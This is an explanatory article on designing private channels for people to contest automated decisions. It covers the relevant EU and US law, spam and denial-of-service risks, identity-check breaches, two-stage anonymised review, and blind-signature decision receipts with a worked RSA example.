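# Private channels for contesting AI decisions, and how to protect them from spam and denial of service

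## What contesting an AI decision involves, and why privacy and filtering conflict

Banks, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms use software to decide who gets a loan, a benefit, an interview or an account. Some of this software applies fixed rules, some relies on machine learning, and some only produces a score that a clerk acts on. Someone who is wrongly refused can often *contest* the decision, which means asking a human to examine it and correct any error. European law and the laws of some US states require many organisations to offer this.

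A person who contests an AI decision (the contester) usually reveals more personal information than the original application contained, because showing that a refusal was wrong requires evidence. The organisation whose system made the decision (the decision-maker) needs human reviewers to read that evidence, and their time is scarce. A channel that asks contesters for little personal information exposes them less, but it is also easier to fill with invented or mass-produced contests, which take up the reviewers' time.

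### One contest from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency's software makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and refuses 200,000 applications, 20,000 of them wrongly. The agency receives 10,000 contests a year, and each takes a reviewer 1.5 hours, for a total of 15,000 hours. Its 12 reviewers have 18,000 hours a year between them, enough for 12,000 contests.

One of the people it wrongly refuses is a cleaner with two employers, whom we will call Marta. The software counted one of her wages twice, which put her over the income limit. Her contest begins with the notice of refusal. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for US government agencies, treats notice as the precondition for everything that follows. Under its standard, the person and any adviser must be able to understand how the agency reached the decision and what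 they would have to present to contest it. If the notice gives only "income too high" as the reason, Marta cannot find the mistake. Listing the income figures would let her find it, but would also reveal them to anyone else in her household who opens the letter. At this stage the agency has her file, and the company that runs the software for it may have it too.

She then fills in the agency's contest form, which asks for her name, case number and phone number, and attaches payslips and three months of bank statements. The statements prove her income, but they also show her pharmacy, her union dues and the people she sends money to, none of which the agency held before. If a payslip is missing, she has to ask an employer for a copy, and the employer may guess why. If she has an adviser, the adviser sees everything. The company that hosts the web form can record her internet address and the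 time she uses it.

The agency's intake clerk opens the contest and uses Marta's case number to confirm that she has *standing*, meaning that the decision affects her and she may therefore contest it. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019), which uses Australian administrative law as a model for contesting algorithms, lists standing first among its features, before notice, reasons, review and remedy.

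A reviewer now compares the old file with the new documents. The reviewer may also need to run the case again to see what went wrong, so Landau and colleagues want agencies to keep records of every version of a system, so that the same inputs still produce the same output at the time of the challenge. The reviewer needs to check wages, household size and the software's arithmetic, but doesn't need Marta's name, which is at the top of every page she sent.

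The answer comes back by post, email or an online inbox, and whoever runs that service can at least see that a message arrived. The next step is correction, in which the agency changes the decision and pays Marta. For this it needs her name and a bank account. Reviewers differ in how much they can correct. In Lyons and colleagues' account of the Australian system, a reviewer who considers the merits can make a fresh decision, whereas a court that reviews only legality sends the case back to the original decision-maker. If the agency's own reviewer turns Marta down and she goes to an outside body, that body gets the file too.

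Only the payment step clearly requires Marta's name. The clerk needs to know that the contest concerns a real refusal, and the reviewer needs the facts of the case. Both also receive her identity because the form collects everything at once. The agency already knows that Marta applied and was refused, but she might still prefer that the caseworkers who handle her application next year not know that she complained about this one.

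Many people never get this far. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. Of these, 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Those who appealed complained of missing instructions, getting no reply, and never reaching a human. Some who hadn't appealed did not know how to or expected no answer. At the invented agency, too, even if all 10,000 contests came from people it had wrongly refused, another 10,000 wrong refusals would stand.

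### The rights behind these channels

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision is based on a contract or the person's explicit consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, as is common for benefits, the statute must contain suitable safeguards, so Marta's right to contest would probably come from national law.

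The EU's AI Act adds two rights that come close to a right to contest a decision. Article 85, in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices AI products. The authority takes complaints into account in its supervision, but this falls short of reopening an individual refusal. Article 86 entitles a person seriously affected by a decision to an explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in it. The explanation comes from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that this right, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, also covers decisions in which a human took part.

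Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's core duties for high-risk systems but not its articles on remedies. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 may still be of little use before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems were also postponed. The Act will not cover high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect unless their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. On that reading, an applicant to an agency that bought its software in 2025 and never altered it might have no enforceable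 right to an explanation until 2030.

Online platforms have a more direct duty under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act. All but the smallest must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about removed posts, suspended accounts and similar decisions, and they may not decide those complaints by automated means alone.

In the United States, two state rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's governor signed the first on 14 May 2026, and only a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI might delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Under the law, as officially summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the company must describe the software's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision. The consumer can then have wrong data corrected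 and request "meaningful human review". Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output.

The Colorado right is limited and not yet fully defined. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from a privacy advocacy group, criticises the exemptions for many industries and the lack of any right to sue. The detailed rules were still an interim draft on 26 October, when Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Lathrop GPM notes that companies owe human review only "to the extent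 commercially reasonable". A company that had received fifty thousand fabricated contests could argue that reviewing them, and the honest ones mixed in with them, was no longer reasonable. If that argument succeeded, people with honest contests could lose their right to human review as well as face delays.

California's duties for automated decisions begin on the same day, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) from the CPPA, the state's privacy regulator. Businesses there must normally let consumers opt out of such decisions. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* describes an exception for businesses that let consumers appeal to a human reviewer, which gives companies an incentive to build an appeal channel.

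### Why filtering needs what privacy removes

Most defences against junk on the internet work by recognising the sender. A mail server blocks an address that sent spam yesterday. A forum lets each account post ten times an hour. A web form texts a code to a phone number, because phone numbers cost money and few people have many of them. Each defence depends on knowing that two submissions came from the same source, or that a source has caused trouble before. Without a name, address or device to identify the sender, every submission appears to come from someone new.

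The text of a contest is now weak evidence that it is genuine, though the agency could still use it. A language model can write ten thousand plausible, differently worded contests for very little money, and a reviewer may spend most of the 1.5 hours on one before discovering that it is invented.

The European Commission has run into the same conflict in enforcing the AI Act. Anyone can use its *AI Act Complaint Tool* to complain under Article 85 about the systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, but the tool is "not an anonymous reporting channel", and complainants must give identification and contact details. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission wants these details to assess standing. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and has a secure inbox where people can answer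 follow-up questions without giving a name, but only people with a professional connection to AI providers may use it.

The Commission already has a working two-way anonymous exchange, but no way to open it to the general public. An insider's report often contains details that an outsider could not have supplied, which is some evidence that the report is genuine. A benefits refusal looks much like 199,999 others, so a complaint about one offers less evidence of this kind.

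People who give their names can also lose control over who sees them and for how long. A third route serves companies that build products on other firms' AI models. PPC Land found that the Commission keeps these complaint files for ten years after closing them, and that the firm complained about can get access to the file to defend itself. Companies can discuss that risk with their lawyers, but a tenant, or a delivery driver who depends on the decision-maker for next month's income, is in a worse position.

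Researchers who write about contestable AI tend to ask for both privacy and traceability but leave designers to resolve the tension between them. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina et al., 2025) lists more than twenty criteria, including privacy-preserving mechanisms, secure logging and safeguards against retaliation. Its score for rating a system has eight properties, including traceability and protection from retaliation, but none is named for privacy. A designer could do well on traceability by logging everything about everyone who contests a decision.

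Privacy without any filter would not help Marta much either. Suppose someone adds 20,000 fabricated contests to the agency's 10,000. The reviewers can handle 12,000 of the 30,000, or 40 per cent. If they take them in random order, only 4,000 of the 10,000 honest contests get a review. Nobody learns anything about Marta, but she may well never get what Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls a "credible second look".

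### Four sources of load

*Flooding* is any rise in the number or length of submissions that strains the body receiving them, even if nobody intends harm, which is often the case. Honest contesters alone can overwhelm the channel. If all 20,000 people whom the agency wrongly refuses were to contest, their cases would take 30,000 hours, and the reviewers have 18,000. Other people will contest in good faith because they misread a rule, and their cases take time too. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to watch the volume of challenges closely, because a high rate may indicate a flaw in the system that calls for redesigning it or switching it off. An agency that only kept the numbers down would lose that warning.

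Agents who file for many people are harder to judge. Individuals need them because, as Landau and colleagues describe, few people on low incomes can pay a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and the paperwork takes time away from work and children. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems and finds public-interest groups supporting affected individuals, coordinating related cases and bringing class actions. Suppose a charity notices that the agency's software counts some wages twice, and files for 800 clients in one afternoon. The contests share their wording and their internet address. An ordinary spam filter could not tell them from an attack, yet they may be the most valuable contests the agency gets all year. A firm that charges per filing and never looks at the files would produce the same pattern, and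 so would a software agent that contests every refusal its users receive. The useful test is whether each contest was filed for a real person who was refused and who agreed to it.

Fabricators want money. A fabricator may be a rightly refused applicant who sends forged payslips, or may invent the whole case. Either way, the fabricator has to win to get the money, which makes the behaviour fairly predictable. If one forged contest in 500 succeeds and pays €3,000, each is worth €6 on average, so filing them makes sense as long as the expense, effort and risk of each one together amount to less than €6.

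That calculation doesn't matter to an attacker who wants the channel to fail, because even a losing contest uses up an hour and a half of the agency's time. The agency can handle 2,000 more contests a year than it receives, so an attacker could use up the spare capacity with fewer than forty a week. A €10 fee would stop the fabricator, but this attacker would need only €20,000 a year. Marta, meanwhile, might not be able to afford the fee.

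Vandals or political opponents of the benefit might want a contest channel to fail. The decision-maker also has a motive, since every successful contest costs it money and causes it some embarrassment. Pi and colleagues list restricting contestation as one of six ways institutions responded to the people challenging them. An institution could gain from a flood of submissions even if it didn't cause it, because the flood would give it a respectable reason to close the channel. Whoever designs the filter should therefore worry about who gets to operate it.

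### The technical terms in plain words

Cryptographers have built tools with which the agency could check something about a sender without recognising the sender. Seven terms recur in that work.

An *anonymity set* is the group of people among whom nobody can pick out the contester. If the agency learns only that a contest comes from someone it refused this year, the set has 200,000 members. If it also learns that the refusal came from a small-town office on 3 March, the set may have four members.

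*Unlinkability* means that nobody can connect two uses of a credential, or connect its use to its issuance. Identical fairground tokens work this way. The cashier who sold them cannot tell which child bought a token found in the carousel's box, but could if the tokens were numbered and the cashier kept a list of buyers.

A *blind signature* is a signature on a message that the signer cannot see. David Chaum, the cryptographer who introduced the idea in the early 1980s, explained it using an envelope lined with carbon paper. A clerk signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto a slip of paper inside. The owner later takes the slip out and uses it. The clerk can recognise the signature as genuine but cannot tell whose slip it was, because the slip was hidden when the clerk signed.

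A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that one of two balls is red and the other green. Ben shows her the balls, then puts them behind his back and either swaps them or doesn't. He shows them again, and Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be below one in a million. Twenty right answers are therefore strong evidence that the colours differ, but Ben still doesn't know which ball is red.

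An *anonymous credential* is a signed statement about a person that the person can show without revealing who they are. Marta's might contain her name, her date of birth and the words "refused in 2026". She shows the agency only the last item, with a zero-knowledge proof that the agency signed the whole credential. If the agency issued such a credential with every decision, it would serve as a *decision receipt*, a token that later proves standing without naming its holder.

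A holder could show the same credential a hundred times, and the agency would take each showing for a new person. A *nullifier*, a value computed from the holder's secret, prevents this by revealing a second use of the same permission without identifying the user. Marta's phone combines her secret with the label "contests 2026" to get, say, 83F1, and sends it with a proof that it was computed correctly. The agency keeps a list of the values it has received and rejects 83F1 if it arrives again. It cannot work back from 83F1 to Marta, and next year's label will give her a new value that nobody can connect with this one.

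In a *Sybil attack*, one actor poses as many people to get around a per-person limit. If the agency allowed one contest per email address, someone could open 500 addresses and file 500 contests. Nullifiers do not stop an attacker who holds 500 separate credentials, so the defence depends on how hard credentials are to get. The agency has an advantage over an open web forum because it issues the refusals, and an outsider cannot forge one. An attacker could still submit 500 false applications, collect 500 genuine refusals and contest them all.

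## Deciding what to hide, and from whom

Marta, the cleaner whose wage the benefits agency's software counted twice, cannot stay anonymous to the end, as a newspaper's source might, if she wants the money. The agency holds her application and knows it refused her, and to correct the refusal somebody there has to find her file, change it and pay her. She can only delay being recognised or limit who recognises her.

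That still leaves a good deal to protect, because most of the people who handle a contest never need her name.

### What can still be hidden

A channel can hide the contester's name so that the reviewer can't judge the name instead of the case, or recognise a neighbour. Blacking out the name is not enough if the reviewer can find the file by searching the case database for an unusual wage. Agrawal, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications*, regard insiders with access as the biggest threat to privacy in public databases, and want independent regulators to oversee who may open which records. For Marta's agency, this would mean giving reviewers no general search function.

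New evidence is harder to keep from the decision-maker. Landau and colleagues argue that people contesting a decision must be able to present legally relevant facts that the automated process left out. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity" and the software looks only at a few diagnoses, an applicant may need to produce a psychiatric history that the agency has never seen. An outside reviewer could read it and send the agency only the conclusion that the treatment is necessary. This works if the agency has to accept the reviewer's conclusion, but if the agency may check it, it will want the history too.

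A contest may also need to be hidden from people around the contester. A landlord who learns that the agency refused a tenant's benefit also learns that next month's rent is in doubt. A request for a missing payslip can alert an employer, so the channel should accept substitutes, such as a tax record that the agency can fetch itself. Sometimes the employer is the decision-maker, for example when software scores warehouse workers. Someone in the personnel department then needs to know who contested a score, but the manager who assigns shifts doesn't.

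Finally, some people want to report a fault without seeking anything for themselves. Suppose a payroll clerk notices that the software counts a wage twice whenever an employer changes payroll provider mid-month. The agency can test this on an invented applicant, so it doesn't need the clerk's name or proof of standing. One such report could lead the agency to correct thousands of decisions.

### Five arrangements

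The table compares five ways of handling identity. The agency still has the original application in all of them, so they differ in who can connect the contest to it.

| Arrangement | Who can connect the contest to a name | Remedy it allows | Abuse it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | Everyone who handles the contest | Full correction and payment | Retaliation; contests in someone else's name |
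| Confidential, through an intermediary such as an ombudsman | The intermediary | Full correction if the contester agrees to be named at the end; otherwise a recommendation or a general repair | Flooding of the intermediary; bulk filing for people who never agreed to it |
| Pseudonymous | Whoever keeps the list that matches codes to names | Full correction once someone consults the list | Snooping in the list; a fresh pseudonym for each contest if people can invent their own |
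| Anonymous with proven standing | Nobody, until the contester claims the correction | A finding that the decision was wrong, then payment if the contester comes forward | Buying or collecting proofs of standing; using one proof many times |
| Fully anonymous | Nobody | Repair of the system, but no individual correction | Unlimited invention |

Contests that name the person filing are the easiest to filter because the agency can check each name against its list of refusals. Anyone fabricating a contest would have to know whom the agency had refused. But everyone who handles the contest learns who complained, which may deter someone who depends on the decision-maker's goodwill from filing.

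An intermediary can shield people from that. It can also combine cases, so that 800 people with the same wage error reach the agency as one finding. Online platforms already face a related kind of outside review. Techdirt describes User Rights, a dispute settlement body under the Digital Services Act that reviews complaints about deleted or moderated posts. But twenty thousand fabricated contests would then go to the ombudsman instead of the agency, and the ombudsman may well have fewer staff.

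Pseudonyms and anonymous proofs of standing differ mainly in whether the agency can identify people whose challenges fail. With pseudonyms, the agency can use a list of codes and names to look up every contester, successful or not. A decision receipt, the token that proves a refusal without naming its holder, would let unsuccessful contesters stay anonymous.

Full anonymity suits the payroll clerk but not Marta, who wants to be paid. The agency could ask people who report faults for a worked example with the inputs, the software's result and the result the rules require. Running the example through the software would probably take minutes, compared with 1.5 hours for a contest. This is a reason to keep fault reports out of the queue for personal contests, where they would wait behind much longer cases and the form would ask for a name that nobody needs.

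### Two-stage contests

In a two-stage contest, a reviewer who sees the facts of the case but not the person's name first decides whether the AI's decision was wrong. Someone else then links the result to the person, only to deliver the correction.

In Marta's case, an intake desk would confirm that the agency refused her, give her contest a random code and remove her name, address and case number. The reviewer would receive her household size, her wages by month, the reason for the refusal and the version of the software that produced it, but would never learn who she is. The reviewer would find that one wage appears twice and that her real income is below the limit. A payment desk would then match the code to her file, change the decision and pay her, without ever seeing her bank statements.

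The correction can still give her away. A caseworker who opens her file next year may see that a refusal was reversed in June and conclude that she complained. The agency can make this harder to infer by finding everyone with the same error and correcting their files together, which it ought to do anyway. If it corrected 800 files on one day, no file would show whose complaint had prompted the corrections.

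The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, has used a procedure with a similar separation. It put Banco Popular Español through resolution in 2017. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, the SRB then reached a preliminary decision on compensation without hearing the bank's former shareholders and creditors, and had to arrange for them to comment. The General Court's judgment in *SRB v EDPS* (2023) describes the two phases. People first registered, and the SRB verified that they were affected shareholders or creditors, after which only those who passed could comment.

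According to the law firm Baker Botts, participants uploaded identity documents when they registered, and each comment later received a random 33-character code. Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *Between nuance and caution* that the SRB staff who processed the comments could not see the registration data or anything else that would link a code to a person. They sorted the comments, merged duplicates and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not tell whether one person or many had made a given point.

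Merging duplicates saves time when a channel is overloaded, because a reviewer can read an argument once even if a thousand people send it. But the shareholders were commenting on a decision and a valuation that concerned all of them, whereas Marta's case depends on her own wages. Even if 800 other people make the same argument as Marta, a reviewer could settle it once but would still have to apply it to each file.

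The SRB's procedure also led to a lawsuit, because its privacy statement had not told participants that Deloitte would receive their comments. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But according to Clifford Chance's (2025) summary of the judgment, the duty to tell people about recipients depends on what the sender knows when it collects the data. An agency that sends coded contests to outside reviewers should therefore name those reviewers on the form. The rules may change somewhat after the coming negotiations. The member states' position on amending them, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus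 negotiating stance*.

Using two stages also adds work. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to black out names in each of the 10,000 contests, that takes 2,500 hours a year, or more than one and a half full-time posts at the agency's 1,500 hours per reviewer. A form that asks for the monthly wage, and for a payslip only if the figure is in dispute, would avoid much of this work. The method also does not suit every case. To decide whether two people live together as a couple, a reviewer may have to judge whom to believe, which is hard to do from a redacted page.

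### How few people a few details leave

Suppose the agency takes the name off a contest but leaves on it the week of the refusal, which of 50 offices handled it and which of 10 standard reasons the notice gave. None of these looks like personal information. If the year's 200,000 refusals are spread evenly, the week narrows them to about 3,846, the office to about 77 and the reason to about 8:

200,000 ÷ (52 × 50 × 10) ≈ 7.7

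The anonymity set has shrunk from 200,000 people to eight.

Eight is also an optimistic estimate, because refusals are never spread evenly. If a small office has 0.5 per cent of all refusals instead of 2 per cent, and the reason accounts for 2 per cent instead of 10, the expected number of matching refusals in a week is 0.4, so a contester who fits the description will usually be the only one. Even a group of eight gives little protection against someone who can see which of its members contacted the agency. Only one refused applicant in twenty contests, so that person will probably find just one name.

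Most of this loss is avoidable. The reviewer needs the reason and the software version to check Marta's case. The reviewer doesn't need the office, and needs the week only if a rule changed around then. If the agency used four versions in the year, each for the same number of refusals, knowing the version and the reason narrows the group to 200,000 ÷ (4 × 10) = 5,000 people.

The wages themselves can identify an applicant, since probably only one has a monthly income of €1,143.27. Rounding the figure doesn't help when a case is so close to the income limit that a few euros decide it. Free text can identify people too, even by their writing style. Someone who has both the contest and the agency's database can often work out whose contest it is, whatever the clerk has blacked out. The calculation protects Marta from reviewers who lack that database, so keeping reviewers out of the database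 matters at least as much as redaction.

### Harm from identity checks

Asking everyone for a passport is an obvious response to fabricated contests, but it creates a collection of passports. Whether such checks, like those of the US consumer bureau, reduce flooding is a separate question.

The chat platform Discord had a contractor use photos of government identity documents to review appeals about users' ages. In 2025 an intruder got into the customer support system and tried to extort a ransom. Discord reported in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the intruder may have seen the identity photos of about 70,000 users. The intruder may also have obtained names, email and internet addresses, and messages to support staff. The hackers claimed to have more than two million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs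 Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord named the contractor as 5CA, but 5CA denied having handled identity documents for Discord.

The breach affected only people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams. Users who appealed a wrong decision about their age may have had a passport photo exposed, which would not have happened if they had accepted the decision.

The longer an organisation keeps such documents, the more a thief can steal. If Marta's agency collected one with each of its 10,000 yearly contests and deleted it after seven days, a thief would find about 190 at any time. If it kept everything for ten years, the thief would find 100,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord later tested another identity vendor, with storage of up to seven days. *Discord relaunches controversial age verification policy for all users* (Valentine, 2026) describes how the company offered alternatives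 to formal identification when it brought back age checks in September 2026.

Collecting internet addresses carries risks, as collecting passports does. Discord communities use a service called Double Counter to stop one person from joining under several accounts, much as a contest channel would need to prevent Sybil attacks. Attackers broke into it on 4 October 2026. They copied identifiers and usernames for some 28 million accounts, with internet addresses and approximate locations for about 27 million, according to Morri (2026), in *Hackean a Double Counter, el bot que cuida servidores de Discord*. A contest channel that detected duplicates by storing everyone's internet address would hold the same kind of data.

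Weak checks also do harm, because they let impostors in. Pavur and Knerr (2019) tested this in *GDPArrrrr* using access requests, which let people in Europe obtain the data an organisation holds about them. With Knerr's consent, Pavur opened an email account in her name and wrote to 150 organisations in two waves of 75. Pavur started with only public information, such as her name, phone number and likely email addresses, then used data from the first wave in the letters of the second. The letter mentioned the one-month legal deadline and offered identity documents only through a secure online portal, which many smaller organisations would not have.

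Just over half of the organisations held data about Knerr. Of those, about a quarter sent sensitive information without any check. Another 15 per cent asked for proof that would have been easy to steal or forge, and about 40 per cent asked for something this attacker could not provide. Three per cent misread the letter and deleted her account. The pair collected more than 60 pieces of personal information, counting each type of data from each organisation once. An education company sent Knerr's full US Social Security number. A security firm sent old leaked passwords, which still opened at least ten of her accounts, including one at a bank.

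Organizations sometimes accepted less proof than they first demanded. A British rail operator asked for a copy of a passport but then accepted a postmarked envelope.

The experiment had one victim, whom the attacker knew, and the two of them chose the organisations without a rigorous method, so the percentages are rough. Results from later tests vary a good deal. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy laws, lists one test in which 10 of 14 false requests succeeded and another in which 15 of 55 did. For *GDPR* (2020), Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues sent requests to more than 300 organisations and found that 50.4 per cent of those that handled them had flaws in identification or delivery.

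The most useful finding for contests may be that about two thirds of the organisations that answered Pavur and Knerr revealed whether Knerr had used their services. Marta's landlord could similarly write to the agency in her name and ask how her contest is going. A channel should give the same reply to everyone who lacks the contest's code, whether or not a contest exists.

The agency can also give impostors less to gain. If it never discloses the file in response to a contest, and pays only into the account it already has on record, someone who contests in Marta's name gets neither her data nor her money. The agency can then use a fairly light identity check for contests and keep the strict one for requests to read the file or change the bank account. Even the most common strong check in Pavur and Knerr's sample required no new document, only that people write from their registered email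 address or log in.

Pavur and Knerr suggest a government service that would confirm someone's identity to a business with a yes or no. That would keep passports out of retailers' inboxes, but the service might learn who was in dispute with whom, and in Marta's case the decision-maker is part of the government. Identity documents also give little protection against the authorities that issue them. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) warns that a state could use access requests to spy on dissidents where organisations rely on identity cards or passports.

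### When the GDPR allows a demand for more identification

European law gives organisations less freedom to ask for identity documents than many seem to assume. Under Article 12(6) of the GDPR, an organisation with "reasonable doubts" about a requester's identity may ask for the additional information necessary to confirm it. The doubt has to concern the particular person, so this hardly supports a passport check for every contester. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says the demand must also be proportionate to the kind of data and the possible damage, according to Alston & Bird's account of its draft guidelines on access requests. The Board considers it disproportionate to ask for a copy of an identity card if the person has already logged in.

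Article 12(6) also covers only requests under Articles 15 to 21, such as access, correction and erasure, while the right to contest an automated decision is in Article 22. The omission may be an oversight. Still, an organisation that demands a passport before it will look at a contest cannot rely directly on Article 12(6), and would have to justify the demand under the GDPR's general limits on collecting data. The need to pay the right person is a reason to check identity at the payment stage, after most of the unsuccessful contests have ended, rather than at the start.

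Under Article 11 (text in Fieldfisher's *Article 11*), an organisation that does not need to know who someone is does not have to keep or collect extra information just to be able to identify them later. If it can show that it cannot identify a person, the rights in Articles 15 to 20 do not apply unless the person supplies the missing information. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stresses that the organisation must first tell the person it cannot identify them and consider any information they offer.

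An agency that deliberately keeps no list matching codes to names could thus be unable to show Marta her contest file unless she has kept her code. Under the Board's stricter draft, anonymous access requests are not valid.

The right to contest a decision is not among those that stop applying under Article 11, and Article 22 does not require people to give a name when they contest one. But Article 12(2) lets an organisation in this position refuse a contest if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person. Someone who contests without giving a name therefore needs another way to link the contest to a real decision.

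## Proving that a decision concerns you without giving your name

Marta has a letter showing that the benefits agency refused her, but her name is on it. If she blacks out the name, the letter proves little, because anyone could type a similar one. She needs proof that only the agency could have made but that it can't trace to her when she uses it.

A decision receipt built on a blind signature meets both conditions. The protocol below is a proposed design that combines existing parts. Engineers developed the central part, a one-use token, to let websites admit visitors without tracking them.

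### From application to contest

The agency first creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check them.

1. Marta applies for the benefit on her phone. The phone picks a long random serial number and *blinds* it, which means disguising it with a second random number. It sends the blinded number with her application.
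2. The agency decides. If it refuses her, it signs the blinded number and sends the result with the notice of refusal.
3. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves the original serial number with a valid signature on it. These two numbers are the receipt.
4. Marta contests the refusal. She sends the receipt and the facts of her case, but no name. The channel checks the signature and looks up the serial number in its list of used ones. If the number is new, the channel adds it to the list and passes the contest to a reviewer.
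5. If the reviewer finds the refusal wrong, Marta gives the payment desk her name and proves that the contest was hers. If she loses, she never has to identify herself.

The phone sends the blinded number before the decision so that the agency can't tell who plans to contest. Only one refused applicant in twenty contests, so if people had to request a receipt after a refusal, the agency would have a list made up mostly of people planning to contest. The notice can still be a paper letter, with the agency's signature printed as a barcode for the phone to scan. An applicant without a smartphone could get a printed receipt in a sealed envelope from a shuffled stack, but would have to trust the agency to shuffle the stack.

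The receipt proves that the agency refused somebody, but not that the facts in the contest are true or belong to that refusal. A rightly refused applicant could invent a case and win, and the payment desk would discover this only when it compared the facts with the file, after a 1.5-hour review. But each refusal allows only one such attempt, so someone who wanted to add 20,000 fabricated contests would now need 20,000 receipts. The list of used numbers also stays small, since even 200,000 of them at 32 bytes each take up only 6.4 megabytes.

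### The arithmetic of a blind signature

The signature uses RSA, a widely used method in which every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number *n*. The public key consists of *n* and an exponent *e*, and the private key is another exponent, *d*. The agency chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives the number back. If *m* is the serial number and *r* the random number that disguises it, the steps are:

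- Blind: the phone computes *m* × *r*^*e*.
- Sign: the agency raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*^*d* × *r*.
- Unblind: the phone divides by *r*, which leaves *m*^*d*, the signature.
- Check: the channel raises the signature to the power *e* and should get *m*.

For example, a toy key could have *n* = 5 × 11 = 55, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27. Marta's phone picks the serial number 9 and the disguise 6.

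- Blind: 6³ = 216, which leaves 51 after division by 55. Then 9 × 51 = 459, which leaves 19. The phone sends 19.
- Sign: 19²⁷ leaves 24. The agency sends back 24.
- Unblind: dividing by 6 here means multiplying by 46, because 6 × 46 = 276 leaves 1. So 24 × 46 = 1,104, which leaves 4.
- Check: 4³ = 64, which leaves 9, the serial number.

The agency has seen 19 and 24, and the channel later receives 9 and 4. Even someone who has both pairs cannot link them. If the serial number had been 2 and the disguise 38, the phone would also have sent 19. Every serial number the phone could have used has exactly one disguise that turns it into 19, so the agency cannot use that number to work out which receipt is Marta's.

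The toy key would not stop a forger. Anyone can split 55 into 5 and 11 and work out the private exponent, whereas a real *n* has about 617 digits. A forger could also work backwards by choosing the signature 7 and computing 7³ = 343, which leaves 13 when divided by 55. That makes 7 a valid signature on the serial number 13. *RSA Blind Signatures*, a specification by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, prevents this by scrambling the serial number with a hash function and adding padding before the phone blinds it. A forger who works backwards then gets a number that fits no known serial number. The specification cites a proof by Lysyanskaya that, under a standard assumption about RSA, someone who obtains a given number of signatures cannot produce even one more, so 200,000 refusals would yield at most 200,000 receipts.

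That assumption may not hold forever. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on the "historic transition" from RSA and related methods to post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Blind RSA receipts would also need a post-quantum replacement. But someone who broke RSA in ten years could only forge receipts. They still couldn't use the blinded numbers to find out who had contested in 2026, because each number would fit every receipt equally well.

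### Privacy Pass tokens

The closest existing standard is Privacy Pass, from the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Of its three documents, RFC 9576 describes the architecture, RFC 9577 describes how a website requests and receives a token, and RFC 9578 describes how an issuer makes one.

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, by Celi, Davidson and colleagues, specifies two kinds of token, one of which is very nearly a decision receipt. The user's device picks a random 32-byte number and joins it to a fingerprint of the website's request and an identifier for the signing key. The device blinds the result, and the issuer signs it with a 2,048-bit RSA key. The finished token is 354 bytes long. Anyone with the public key can check it, so an ombudsman could run the contest channel without asking the agency about each receipt. Checking the other kind requires the private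 key, so it would suit only a channel that the agency ran itself or trusted with that key.

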